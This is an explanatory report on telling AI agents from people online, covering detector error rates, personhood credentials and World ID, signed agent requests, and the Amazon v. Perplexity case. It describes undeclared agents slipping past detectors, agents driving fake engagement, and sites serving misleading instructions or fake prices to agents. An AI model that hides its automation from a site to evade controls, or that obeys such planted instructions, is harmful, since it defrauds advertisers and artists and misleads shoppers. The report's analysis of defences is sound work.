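The detector is the same in all three rows. Most of its flags are correct only when agents make up more than about 2.9% of visits. When they make up 2%, a site that wants 95% of its flags to be correct would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.09% without catching fewer agents.

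Both rates are uncertain. The 2.58% is four sessions out of 155, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 6.5%. If 2% of visits came from agents, people could make up between 28% and 79% of flagged visits. The uncertainty is even greater because each student in FP-Agent produced nine or ten sessions, so the 155 probably came from fewer than twenty students. Showing that a detector flags fewer than one person in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent human visits with none flagged. The 87% depends on which programs the researchers chose to include. It also falls to 80% without the component that flags unfamiliar traits, and a person with an unusual computer could have such traits too.

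The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the site does with it. If an advertising network didn't bill for flagged visits, a publisher with only human readers would lose about 2.6% of its advertising income, which it could survive. If a shop blocked the same visits, it would turn away one customer in 39. A streaming service that withheld a musician's royalties because a detector had flagged a few devoted listeners would do more harm, and the musician couldn't easily prove the mistake.

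If errors were independent, requiring a flag on each of two visits would catch 76% of agents and flag only 0.07% of people. If 2% of accounts were agents, about 4% of the flagged accounts would then be human. But a person whose typing or computer looks odd on Monday will probably look odd on Tuesday as well, so the errors would fall repeatedly on the same people. The site would also have to recognise each visitor from one visit to the next.

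### The people missing from the tests

All of FP-Agent's human data came from undergraduates at one university. Students type quickly, know how websites work and are mostly young. Nilforushan and colleagues reused this data for their false-positive rate, and they acknowledge that the rate doesn't cover phones, Apple's browser engine, privacy extensions or assistive tools. Phones are a particularly large omission because their users tap buttons without first moving a pointer across the page, so a detector trained only on desktop visits could treat every phone user as suspicious.

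Assistive technology can produce many of the patterns that exposed the agents. Blind people who use screen readers usually move between links and fields with the keyboard, so the page may receive no pointer events. Dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once, much as Atlas and Comet do by pasting. Someone with a motor disability may use a switch or eye tracker that makes the pointer jump, or may take a long time to react when a new field appears. Password managers also fill in forms instantly, including for people with no disability. None of the experiments measured how often detectors flag these people. Detection could be especially unfair to blind visitors, because the detector might send them to an audio CAPTCHA that software solves more easily than they do.

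A site could avoid some of these errors by training its detector on sessions from people who use such tools. To do that, it would need to know which visitors have disabilities, or recruit enough volunteers to represent very different ways of using a computer. Treating every session without pointer movement as human would be simpler, but then almost any agent would pass.

The same measurements also identify people. Kang and colleagues cite Crichton and colleagues, who analysed the browsing behaviour of more than 150,000 users over two years and found that each person's habits were distinctive and changed slowly. A user lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new session. FP-Agent's combined classifier also took about 60 seconds to reach its best accuracy, so a site that collects enough behaviour to recognise an agent may also have enough to recognise a returning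 visitor who hasn't logged in. Apple's device tokens are designed to hide the visitor's identity from the site.

People who send agents lose some privacy as well. If a site can work out which model is behind a visit, it can choose instructions known to mislead that model. Lugoloobi and colleagues regard this as the main danger of their method. A dishonest shop might use such instructions to steer the agent towards a more expensive product.

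A site could limit the exposure by calculating the features on the visitor's own computer and collecting only a suspicion score. But whoever controls that computer could change the score before sending it.

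## Proof of personhood

CAPTCHAs and behavioural detectors test whether a visitor is human, but someone who fakes engagement usually also needs many accounts that look like different people. By his own count, Michael Smith had 1,040 streaming accounts in 2017, and the services would presumably have stopped paying him if they had known that one man ran them all. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party gains money or influence by operating many accounts that pass as separate people.

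An engagement system must ensure that its accounts belong to different people, but it doesn't need to identify them. A forum can leave every voter anonymous as long as nobody votes twice. Ordinary login security stops people from using someone else's account, but not from opening several of their own. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) designs an identity system for AI agents in which digital signatures prevent impersonation, but only the cost of registering limits how many valid identities one party can create. John Douceur of Microsoft showed in 2002 that a network can't reliably rule out Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, unless a trusted authority vouches for its members.

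*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital certificate that such an authority could issue to show that its holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person at most one. The holder can use it at many websites, and neither the issuer nor the sites can connect those uses, even if they pool their records. The proposal builds on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s.

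### From enrolment to a new account

Adler and colleagues sketch one way to build this, which works roughly as follows for someone joining a streaming service:

1. The person applies to an issuer, such as a government or a company. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and hasn't enrolled before.
2. The person's phone creates two matching numbers, a secret key and a public key. The secret stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials.
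3. When the person opens an account, the phone proves to the streaming service that it holds the secret for some key on the list, without revealing which key.
4. The phone also sends a code called a nullifier, which it computes by hashing the secret together with the service's name. The proof covers this calculation too, so the person can't make up a code.
5. The service looks for the code in its records. If the code is new, the service stores it and opens the account. If the code is already there, the same person has enrolled before.

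The same secret and service name always produce the same code, while another service's name produces an unrelated one. Two services that compare their records therefore find no codes in common. Cryptographers developed the idea for digital cash, to catch people who spent the same coin twice. The codes also let a service count each person's accounts, whereas Apple's device tokens hide how many accounts share a phone. A service can allow each person three accounts instead of one, and it can ban someone without learning their name.

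The issuer needs to remember who has enrolled, but not which key each person received. If it relies on passports, it can store passport numbers and keys in separate lists, though if only one person enrolled at 10:04 and only one key was added at 10:04, the times would still link them. Lost phones are a harder problem, because an issuer that doesn't know which key belonged to whom can't cancel the lost one. If it issues another anyway, anyone could get a second credential by falsely reporting a loss. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so that a lost credential soon stops working and its owner doesn't have to wait long for a new one.

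### Proving membership without naming the member

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) notes that a person can prove they are over 18 without revealing their birth date. With a personhood credential, a person proves that they hold the secret for one of the keys on a list, without revealing which key.

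In one challenge-response method, the holder sends a starting number, the site replies with a random challenge, and the holder computes an answer from the starting number, the challenge and the secret. Someone without the secret can answer correctly only by knowing the challenge in advance and choosing a starting number to fit it.

A holder can use that loophole to hide which key is theirs. For every key except their own, they choose a challenge in advance and prepare a fake answer to it. The site then sends one overall challenge, and the challenges for all the keys must add up to it. The holder has already fixed the others, so the challenge for their own key is whatever remains, and they need the real secret to answer it.

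Suppose the list contains only Ana and Ben. All the calculations below keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, and each public key is 2 raised to the power of the owner's secret. Ana's secret is 7, so her public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. Ben's public key is 9.

1. For her own key, Ana picks the random number 4 and computes 2⁴ = 16. For Ben's key, she picks the challenge 2 and the answer 8, then works backwards to the starting number that fits them, which is 6. She sends 16 and 6.
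2. The site sends the challenge 5.
3. Ana has used 2 on Ben's key, so 3 remains for hers. Her answer is 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so she can shorten this to 3.
4. The site checks that 2 raised to each answer equals the starting number times the key raised to its challenge. For Ana's key, 2³ = 8, and 16 × 13³ also leaves 8. For Ben's, 2⁸ leaves 3, and so does 6 × 9². The challenges 3 and 2 add up to 5.

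Both answers pass, and the site can't tell which one Ana prepared in advance. Real systems use far larger numbers, so guessing the challenge is hopeless. This kind of proof gets longer with every key on the list, so a system with millions of members needs a more compact method. World, which runs the largest personhood system, has released free software for creating zero-knowledge proofs on phones (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*).

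### Checking that an applicant is new

The cryptography can't be used to detect whether the issuer gave one person two credentials. Issuers can check this with biometric scans, official documents or vouching by other people, and each method has different weaknesses.

World verifies people by scanning their irises. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the project, and his company Tools for Humanity builds the Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and eyes. Almost everyone has irises, so the method works for people without identity papers, but applicants have to travel to an Orb. The system compares each new iris with all the earlier ones, so the risk of a false match grows with the number of members. If it wrongly matched two different people once in a trillion comparisons, a new applicant's chance of being wrongly rejected would be about 1 in 55,000 with 18 million members and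 1 in 1,000 with a billion.

Government documents that already contain a chip need no new hardware. A phone can read the signed data in a modern passport, but for many American identity cards a site has to rely on a photograph, which AI can fake. People with two nationalities may have two passports, and Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. In countries with good records, however, document checks can reach many more people than Orbs do. Kimery (2026) reports in *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale* that the US Social Security system has 105 million online accounts, with Login.gov and ID.me checking identities. Those accounts identify their owners, so an issuer would have to add the zero-knowledge step to turn them into personhood credentials. British Columbia's government already issues a similar credential.

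In social vouching, existing members confirm that a newcomer is real. This requires no documents or scans, but the members may not know whether the newcomer has already joined. Someone whose colleagues, relatives and chess club don't know each other might enrol once through each group. Vouching systems have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, one of the best known, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

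### How far World ID has spread

World had 10 million verified people in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. The number reached 16.9 million by late September, when Eightco (2025), a company that invests in World's cryptocurrency, gave a goal of 100 million within 12 months. In July 2026 Eightco (2026) put the total at more than 18 million, so World had added only one or two million people in ten months.

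Larger user counts for World usually include people who haven't visited an Orb. Eightco said in a July statement that more than 39 million people had joined, over twice the number verified. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found a similar gap in April 2025. World has since made its ID app available in more than 150 countries, but users still need an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

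Several large services accept World ID. In an April 2026 release, World listed Tinder, Zoom, Docusign, Okta and the software company Vercel as partners. On Tinder, people who verify with an Orb get a badge and, for a limited time, five free "boosts" that move their profile to the top locally. World also offers musicians a way to reserve concert tickets for verified people. A one-per-person limit suits ticket sales because touts profit by buying many tickets.

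World ID for Zoom became generally available to business customers in October. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are among the first firms trying it, and that World offers to install Orbs in its clients' offices. Some of the firms or their crypto arms had bought World's token, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand. World announced tools for banks at the same time but named no bank as a customer.

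World says people have used its IDs more than 475 million times, or about 26 times per verified person over three years. That is enough for occasional sign-ups, but an advertising network counts several views on a single page. About six billion people use the internet, so a network that paid only for views by people with an Orb-verified ID would currently exclude about 99.7% of its human audience.

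### What regulators have ordered

Privacy authorities and courts have acted against World in at least seven places. Torpey lists all of them except Germany, whose order CryptoSlate reported.

| Place | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024 | Blocked World's operations |
| Portugal | March 2024 | Ordered World to stop collecting biometric data |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Ordered World to stop all scanning |
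| Germany (Bavaria) | December 2024 | Gave World a month to offer a lawful way to delete data |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | Suspended World's operations |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Banned further collection and ordered deletion |
| Philippines | September 2025 | Ordered World to stop processing personal data |

In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the High Court of Kenya found that Tools for Humanity had induced people to consent to iris scans by paying them in its own cryptocurrency. The court also faulted the company for skipping a required privacy assessment. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional-rights group, had brought the case. Kenya's data protection office confirmed on 20 January 2026 that the company had deleted the scans, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans iris data after High Court ruling*.

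GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns* reports that the Philippine privacy commission also considered the payment undue influence and the iris scans excessive for proving that someone is human. Tools for Humanity planned to ask the commission to reconsider, and a local representative said the company doesn't store, sell or buy biometric data, according to Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025).

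Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD, ordered World to halt operations in the city after ten covert visits to six of the project's premises, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong orders crypto project Worldcoin to halt operations in city* (2024). PCPD's *The Operation of the Worldcoin Project in Hong Kong* concluded that the project broke the city's privacy law, and PCPD (2024) asked the public to report any site that kept scanning. World appealed against the German order to delete biometric data and said it had already deleted its old iris codes, according to bitbank's *ドイツのバイエルン州当局、Worldに対し生体データの削除を命じる*.

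These authorities objected to how World obtained and handled the data, and didn't assess whether it had caught people enrolling twice. Their decisions still affect how well the system can work, because a personhood system needs many members and World attracted some of them by paying them. Other issuers face similar legal risks. Rijo (2026) reports in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* that Spain's data protection authority fined Yoti, a British digital identity company, €950,000 in 2026 over its use of biometrics, and that Yoti halted its Digital ID app there.

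### Renting and selling a credential

A valid proof shows that somebody enrolled, but someone else may now be using the account. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them over to AI systems, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for bots. A click farm could also hire workers who each have their own valid credential.

There is some evidence of a trade in credentials. In 2024 Singapore's police investigated seven people suspected of running services that bought and sold Worldcoin accounts and tokens. Payments for scans are better documented. People in Kenya accepted cryptocurrency worth about $55 (K24 Digital, *ICJ hails ruling against Worldcoin in Kenya*), and people in the Philippines accepted between 2,000 pesos, or about $36, and $100 (Ronda 2025, *NPC halts TFH biometrics collection*). These figures suggest that a buyer in a poor country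 wouldn't need to offer thousands of dollars. They aren't resale prices, though, because the people scanned kept control of their credentials.

Suppose a website uses credentials to limit each person to one account, and an account earns its owner $5 a month. Someone who rents another person's credential gains at most $5 a month from it, minus the rent and other costs. A credential bought for $55 takes eleven months to pay for itself. If credentials expire after six months and only the original holder can renew them, the buyer earns $30 and loses $25 overall.

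But the $5 limit comes from the site's payment rules. Smith expected to gross about $95 a month from each account, or $84 after an $11 subscription. If the services had required personhood credentials, he would have needed 1,040 people, but he could have paid them $20 a month each and still kept about $66,000 a month. The next table shows how many credentials a faker needs to make $1 million a year. Its first row uses the account described earlier that listens as much as an average subscriber, with a family plan and a cheap agent.

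| Monthly profit per account before rent | Credentials needed if holders charge nothing | Credentials needed if holders take half the profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1.17 | 71,000 | 142,000 |
| $5 | 17,000 | 33,000 |
| $84 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Recruiting 33,000 people is far harder than opening 33,000 accounts, and any recruit could report the scheme. At $84 an account, though, a faker needs only about as many people as a large company employs. A credential therefore works best alongside a limit on how much each account can earn.

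Rankings are more vulnerable, because the first ten votes can lift a new post a long way, as they did under Reddit's old formula. A credential would stop one person from casting all ten, but a promoter could buy the other nine for $2 each, or only $18 in total.

### Checking that the holder is present

A service can make it harder to rent out a credential by checking again after enrolment that its holder is present. World's version for Zoom compares a live selfie and the call video with the face image that the Orb took, which is stored on the person's phone. If all three match, the participant gets a badge. Each check lasts 24 hours by default, or up to 30 days if the employer prefers. Until the next check, the badge shows only that the person was present at the last one.

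Such checks would make it much harder to buy a credential outright, because the buyer would need the seller's face for every check. They would do less to prevent renting. If a streaming service asked for a ten-second selfie every day, a holder earning $2 an hour would need to be paid about 17 cents a month for the time, which an account earning $5 a month could easily cover.

Selfies alone may also become easy to fake. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can already produce a convincing picture of a person holding an identity card. World's check is stronger because it starts from an image that an Orb signed, but it still depends on the phone sending a genuine live picture. If a service asked for a selfie before every song, real listeners would leave.

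None of these checks detects coercion. An employer, a relative or a trafficker who forced someone to enrol could also force them to take the selfies, and the proofs would still be valid.

### Lending a credential to your own agent

People may also use their credential to open an account and then let an AI agent run it. Whether that matters depends on what the site wants to count. If an agent casts its owner's one vote as the owner wishes, the vote still reflects one person's opinion, but a song the agent plays when nobody is there is not evidence of listening, even though the account belongs to a real person.

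Many copies of an agent can also run at once, and *AI Identity* (2026) warns that hundreds of them could present the same credential to inflate a vote or a reputation score. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that agents can't have personhood credentials of their own because there is no obvious way to say what counts as one agent when it has no body to scan and copying it costs almost nothing.

Counting the people behind the agents avoids this problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends at most one root credential per person and a verifiable link between each agent and its owner. If Ana sent 200 agents to a forum, they would all produce the same site-specific code, and the forum would count one vote. World and Okta, which makes login software, plan to use such links to limit how much agent traffic each person can send to a service.

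Reviews in an open registry of AI agents show what can happen without such a limit. ERC-8004, a standard for several blockchains, lets anyone register an agent and leave feedback on others. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found signs of Sybil attacks in most of the feedback it examined on the blockchain Base. It flagged 713 of the 770 reviews that declared a proof of payment, or 92.6%, the same share as among reviews with no evidence of any transaction. Declaring a proof of payment therefore didn't make a review look more trustworthy, though the detection method may have made mistakes.

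A service that wants human attention may forbid its members to use agents. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for signs of agent use, such as an account that is active at all hours. An agent that is active only during its owner's usual hours would pass that test, so the service would again need the behavioural detectors, which produce false positives.

### Exclusion, biometric risk and control over issuing

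A site that required personhood credentials would shut out people who couldn't get one, including those who have no documents, live far from an Orb, or struggle with the technology. Adler and colleagues reply that sites should make credentials optional for basic services and accept several issuers. However, optional credentials can still put pressure on people, because if most honest users have one, sites and readers will start to distrust everyone who doesn't. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that readers may discount posts by people without a credential, or even dismiss them as disinformation, but they don't show how a site could reward verified accounts without penalising the rest.

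Biometric data carries a different risk because nobody can replace a stolen iris. The Philippine commission gave this as a reason for its order, according to Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by global identity platform*. World replies that it now keeps no biometric data and stores the Orb's images on the user's phone. But a system that turns away people who have already enrolled must keep something to compare a new scan with. World's foundation has built software that splits the comparison of iris codes among several parties, which makes a leak much less likely. Users still have to trust that the parties won't combine their shares and that each Orb matches its published design. Issuers that use documents don't collect iris scans, but they exclude more people.

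The hardest objection to answer may be about who controls issuing. A government could deny credentials to its critics. A dishonest issuer could add a thousand of its own keys to the list, creating a thousand imaginary people, and the privacy protections for real members would hide them too. Auditors could compare the number of keys with the number of enrolments, but only if they had reliable enrolment records. World has a conflict of interest, since Altman also runs a company that sells AI agents. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI when they wrote *Personhood credentials*, although the paper says it endorses no particular system.

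Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, which limits the power of each but also lets one person open more accounts. If a site accepts credentials from five independent issuers, one person can open five accounts, and the most a faker can gain per person rises from $5 a month to $25. The site could accept fewer issuers, but that would give people less choice. Adler and colleagues argue for limiting the number of credentials per person but don't say what the limit should be. It probably has to differ between services, because five votes per person would harm a small forum more than five accounts per person would harm a streaming service.

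The last objection concerns anonymity. Site-specific codes keep a credential from linking someone's accounts, but websites can still link them through network addresses, browser fingerprints and typing habits. A limit of one account per person would also stop someone who writes about their job under one name from opening a second account to discuss an illness, or from returning after an unfair ban. Allowing several accounts would let people keep such topics separate, but it would also give fakers more accounts to rent. Adler and colleagues leave open whether people should have a right to more than one verified account, and how someone without training in cryptography could confirm that an issuer keeps its privacy promises.

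## Agents that identify themselves

Detectors and credentials both exist because websites can't trust visitors to identify themselves accurately. An honest agent could say that it is automated, but any program can send any name. The attackers who tested stolen passwords, for example, used a popular agent's name. A digital signature would have exposed them, because it lets a website check that a request came from the company it names.

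### How an agent signs a request

The main signing method for agents is Web Bot Auth. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google are drafting its rules, most recently Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. It works as follows:

1. The operator, usually the company that runs the agent, creates a secret key and a matching public key. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* asks for keys of a common type called Ed25519.
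2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
3. Before the agent requests a page, its software writes a short text that includes the site's name and an expiry time, and signs it with the secret key. The request carries the signature, a list of what it covers and the location of the key directory.
4. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, looks up the public key, rejects expired signatures, rebuilds the text from the request and checks the signature against it.
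5. The website applies its own policy, which may be to serve the agent, charge it, slow it down or refuse it.

The arithmetic resembles Ana's proof, except that the challenge comes from a hash instead of from the website. Suppose the operator's secret is 7 and its public key is 13, again keeping remainders after division by 23. The software picks 4 and computes the starting number 2⁴ = 16. It then hashes the starting number together with the text to get the challenge, say 3, and works out the answer, also 3, as before. The website computes the same hash and checks that 2³ = 8 equals 16 × 13³, which also leaves 8. If someone alters the text, the hash changes, say to 5. Then 16 × 13⁵ leaves 18 instead of 8, so the signature fails.

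According to Cloudflare, the expiry time stops an attacker from reusing a captured signed request later. But a copy can still pass at the same site until the signature expires, so short lifetimes are safer.

Web Bot Auth is not yet an official standard. In July 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's protocols, still listed Meunier and Major's text as an individual draft. The June version was intended only to be informational, but the August version is intended to become a standard.

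### What a signature says about the visitor

A signature identifies the operator, but thousands of people may send agents through the same operator. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced "signed agents" as a separate category for such services. The category required that an end user direct the agent, that the platform running it sign its requests, and that the agent follow Cloudflare's policy.

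On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare merged signed agents into its wider list of verified bots. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires a bot to identify itself honestly and not abuse the access it gains. A bot can identify itself with a signature or by publishing its network addresses. Cloudflare labels each bot "direct" if only its operator can send requests, or "intermediary" if many end users can. A site may trust an intermediary without trusting all its users, so Cloudflare is experimenting with a header that names the party behind each request. In the Cloudflare blog post *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker concede that the header may work only for users who can accept being identifiable.

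The 2025 definition assumed that a remote platform does the signing, which suits agents in the cloud. An agent in its owner's browser would need either a key on the owner's computer, which the owner could copy and use to sign anything, or a service that signs for it elsewhere. Signing is therefore easiest for the agents that websites can already detect most easily. Meta's Muse runs in the cloud and could sign its requests, but Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself.

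In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) supports signing each request but argues that Cloudflare has made itself the judge of who is trustworthy, which protects its own business. Any website can verify a signature without Cloudflare because the keys are public. But a small site has no practical way to evaluate hundreds of operators, so it will probably rely on someone else's list of trusted ones.

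### Signed agents in 2026

Operators' yearly submissions to register bots with Cloudflare have risen roughly sevenfold, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026), though the figure covers all bots, not just AI agents. Edge Network, which sells bot protection, calls adoption of Web Bot Auth "early and uneven" in its documentation, *Verified AI Agents*. Google signs the requests of its AI browsing agent, for example, but not those of its search crawler.

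Payment networks have their own schemes for shopping agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth and lets a shop distinguish an agent that is browsing from one that is ready to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent its own payment token in place of the customer's card number. A shop has more reason to accept an agent that has a recognised way to pay.

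Few agents seem to be using any of these schemes, since only 2.3% of the legitimate sessions in Arkose's count carried a verified identity.

### Checking that a visitor is an agent

A valid signature doesn't show that a language model is involved, because an operator can sign requests from a simple script. This matters to services built for agents, since scripts can flood them with junk at almost no cost. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a reversed CAPTCHA that is easy for a language model and hard for a script.

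Their software holds 40 story templates on subjects such as clinical trials and food safety. It fills one with random names and values and asks a question about the resulting story. In one example, a 624-word report describes tests of six substances among irrelevant numbers, and the question is which of two receptors had the higher reading on a measure of potency. The software already has the answer because it generated the values, while the visitor has to find them in the text. Creating and checking a question takes the server about a third of a millisecond.

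Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. Xu and Li also wrote two scripts for comparison. One looked for nearby matching words and scored 21%, and the other scored 4%. The better script would have about a 91% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts, so a service would have to limit retries or, as Xu and Li suggest, discard questions that simple scripts can answer.

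The models used 1,647 tokens per question on average, which would cost about 0.07 cents at the small-model prices used earlier, less than a human CAPTCHA solver charges. A visitor could also use a model to pass one test and then send a thousand submissions by script. To prevent this, a service would have to test visitors repeatedly, which would slow honest agents by several seconds each time.

Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without a test. They recorded 720 visits to a mock shop by 12 people, three agents and several scripts, some of which imitated people or agents. They trained four classifiers and tested them on a task and on people absent from the training data. The average accuracy was 95.8%, and every error confused a script with an agent. But the human test visits came from only four people, and the agents all used models from one family.

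Xu and Li combine the evidence into a score from 0 to 100. A visitor gets 100 by passing the test or by having a verified declaration, even though Xu and Li note that a script can use a valid identity. In advertising and streaming, the test wouldn't stop fakers who already use real agents, because those agents would pass.

### When it pays to stay silent

Sites can easily block an agent that identifies itself. Lee and Becker announced in July 2026 that, from 15 September, new sites on Cloudflare would by default block agents on pages with ads. They reason that an ad shows the site's owner wanted a person to see the page. Cloudflare used to let verified bots in by default, but verification now only makes a bot eligible for access if the site accepts its category.

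Self-identification was also a disadvantage in the FP-Agent experiment, where Cloudflare's free controls blocked only one agent, which was listed in Cloudflare's own directory. Publishers have little reason to encourage agents to identify themselves, since publishers earn nothing from ad views by agents that do.

Suppose sites admit a share *a* of declared agents and catch a share *c* of undeclared ones, and each catch costs the operator as much as losing *P* further visits. Declaring pays when

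a > (1 − c) − c × P

If half of sites admit declared agents and sites catch a fifth of undeclared ones, declared agents get in 50% of the time and undeclared agents 80%. Declaring is then the better choice only if the penalty for being caught is worth more than 1.5 successful visits. If sites catch only 2% of undeclared agents, the penalty must be worth more than 24 visits. Operators therefore have reason to declare their agents only if detection is good, and staying undeclared is currently much less risky for an operator whose agent runs in its owner's browser than for one whose agents run in the cloud.

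Cloudflare wants to raise the penalty, and Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". This threat may influence a company with a reputation, but a fraudster has no status to lose and can register again under another name.

In another Cloudflare post, *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore argue that declaring themselves should reduce friction for agents with nothing to hide. They plan a queue for legitimate agents and harsher treatment for bad bots, including serving them pages with fake prices. If a site mistakenly served those pages to an undeclared shopping agent, the agent might recommend the wrong product. That risk would give the agent's maker a reason to declare it, but the mistake would harm the shopper.

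As more honest agents declare themselves, failing to declare becomes stronger evidence of fraud. Suppose a site recognises 1,000 agent sessions, of which 900 are delegated and 100 are fraudulent, and no fraudulent agent declares itself. The fraudulent share of undeclared sessions rises from 10% if no delegated agents declare themselves to 100% if they all do.

| Delegated agents that declare | Silent delegated agents | Fraudulent share of silent agents |
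|---|---|---|
| 2.3%, as in Arkose's count | 879 | 10% |
| 80% | 180 | 36% |
| 98% | 18 | 85% |

Edge Network's sample policy sends verified agents to a separate interface, admits visitors who look human and blocks everything else. At the current rate of declaration, it would block about nine honest agents for every fraudulent one. If that rate were 98%, most of the agents it blocked would be fraudulent.

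The table leaves out agents that a site mistakes for people. A missing signature doesn't give them away, because people don't sign their requests either. Fraudsters who want their clicks to count as human have no reason to declare their agents, so sites still need detectors to find them. Lee and Elmore also observed visits that shifted from a person to an agent and back, so a site may need to check every request in a visit.

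### Amazon v. Perplexity

An undeclared shopping agent led to the first major US court case on the subject. Perplexity's Comet is a browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, and it repeated this after the launch. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a name showing that an agent was active, which would have let Amazon block it. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the name after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

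Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon had a helpful precedent in a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The court held that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though Facebook's users had shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In March 2026 the trial court ordered Perplexity to keep its Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit soon suspended that order.

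On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled it. The law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions but did not connect to Amazon's. They wrote that the 2016 case was a poor guide because the court had assumed that the company had accessed Facebook and had focused on whether it had permission.

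The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. They found only weak evidence that the Assistant harmed Amazon by worsening the shopping experience or creating security risks. But they limited the ruling to the facts before them and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or might control the Assistant closely enough that Perplexity itself would count as accessing Amazon.

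The ruling may protect Muse less, because Meta's own cloud computers open Amazon's pages. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) likewise describes the ruling's effect as limited to agents that run on the shopper's machine.

The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

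Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove the store from the agent. Shoppers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. So Amazon can block an agent it recognises without winning in court, but doing so turns away its own customers.

### Should agents have to disclose themselves?

Existing disclosure laws mostly protect people who talk to software. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to deceive someone about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and the EU's AI Act requires many systems that interact with people to reveal that they are AI. Neither was written to help a website learn whether an AI agent is operating a shopper's browser.

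Amazon argues that an agent should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Its spokesperson compared agents to food-delivery apps, which have to deal with the restaurants whose meals they sell. Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it launched its own agents in 2025 and complains that outside agents bypass its personalised shopping pages.

The opposing argument is that software a person chooses acts as that person. EFF told the Ninth Circuit that users operate the Assistant, and Perplexity compared it to Safari filling in an address at checkout. If Safari does not need Amazon's permission to do that, it is hard to say how much more a tool must do before it needs permission. A general duty to disclose automation might also cover dictation software or programs that help disabled people navigate a page. As long as shops can refuse agents, a duty to disclose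 would effectively let them choose which software their customers use.

Advertisers have a stronger claim to disclosure than shops do, because they pay for human attention and an undeclared agent can make them pay for ads no person sees. A narrower rule could require agents to tell the company counting ad views that no person is looking, without revealing the operator or the user. The shop would not receive this message, so it could not use it to refuse the customer. Browsers would need a way to send the message separately from the page request, and fraudsters would ignore the rule.

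## Payment rules that make faking unprofitable

Even if a fraudster's agent never declares itself or triggers a detector, the fraudster's income depends on the rule that turns plays or clicks into payments. A service can change that rule without knowing which of its visitors are human.

### One fake account under two rules

Suppose a streaming service has ten subscribers who pay $10 each, and it passes $70 of the $100 to artists. Nine are people who each play 100 songs a month. The tenth is an uploader who uses software to play their own songs 2,100 times. Under the pro-rata rule, each of the 3,000 plays earns 2.33 cents, so the uploader collects $49 on a $10 fee. The artists the other nine played share $21, instead of the $63 they would have shared without the fake account.

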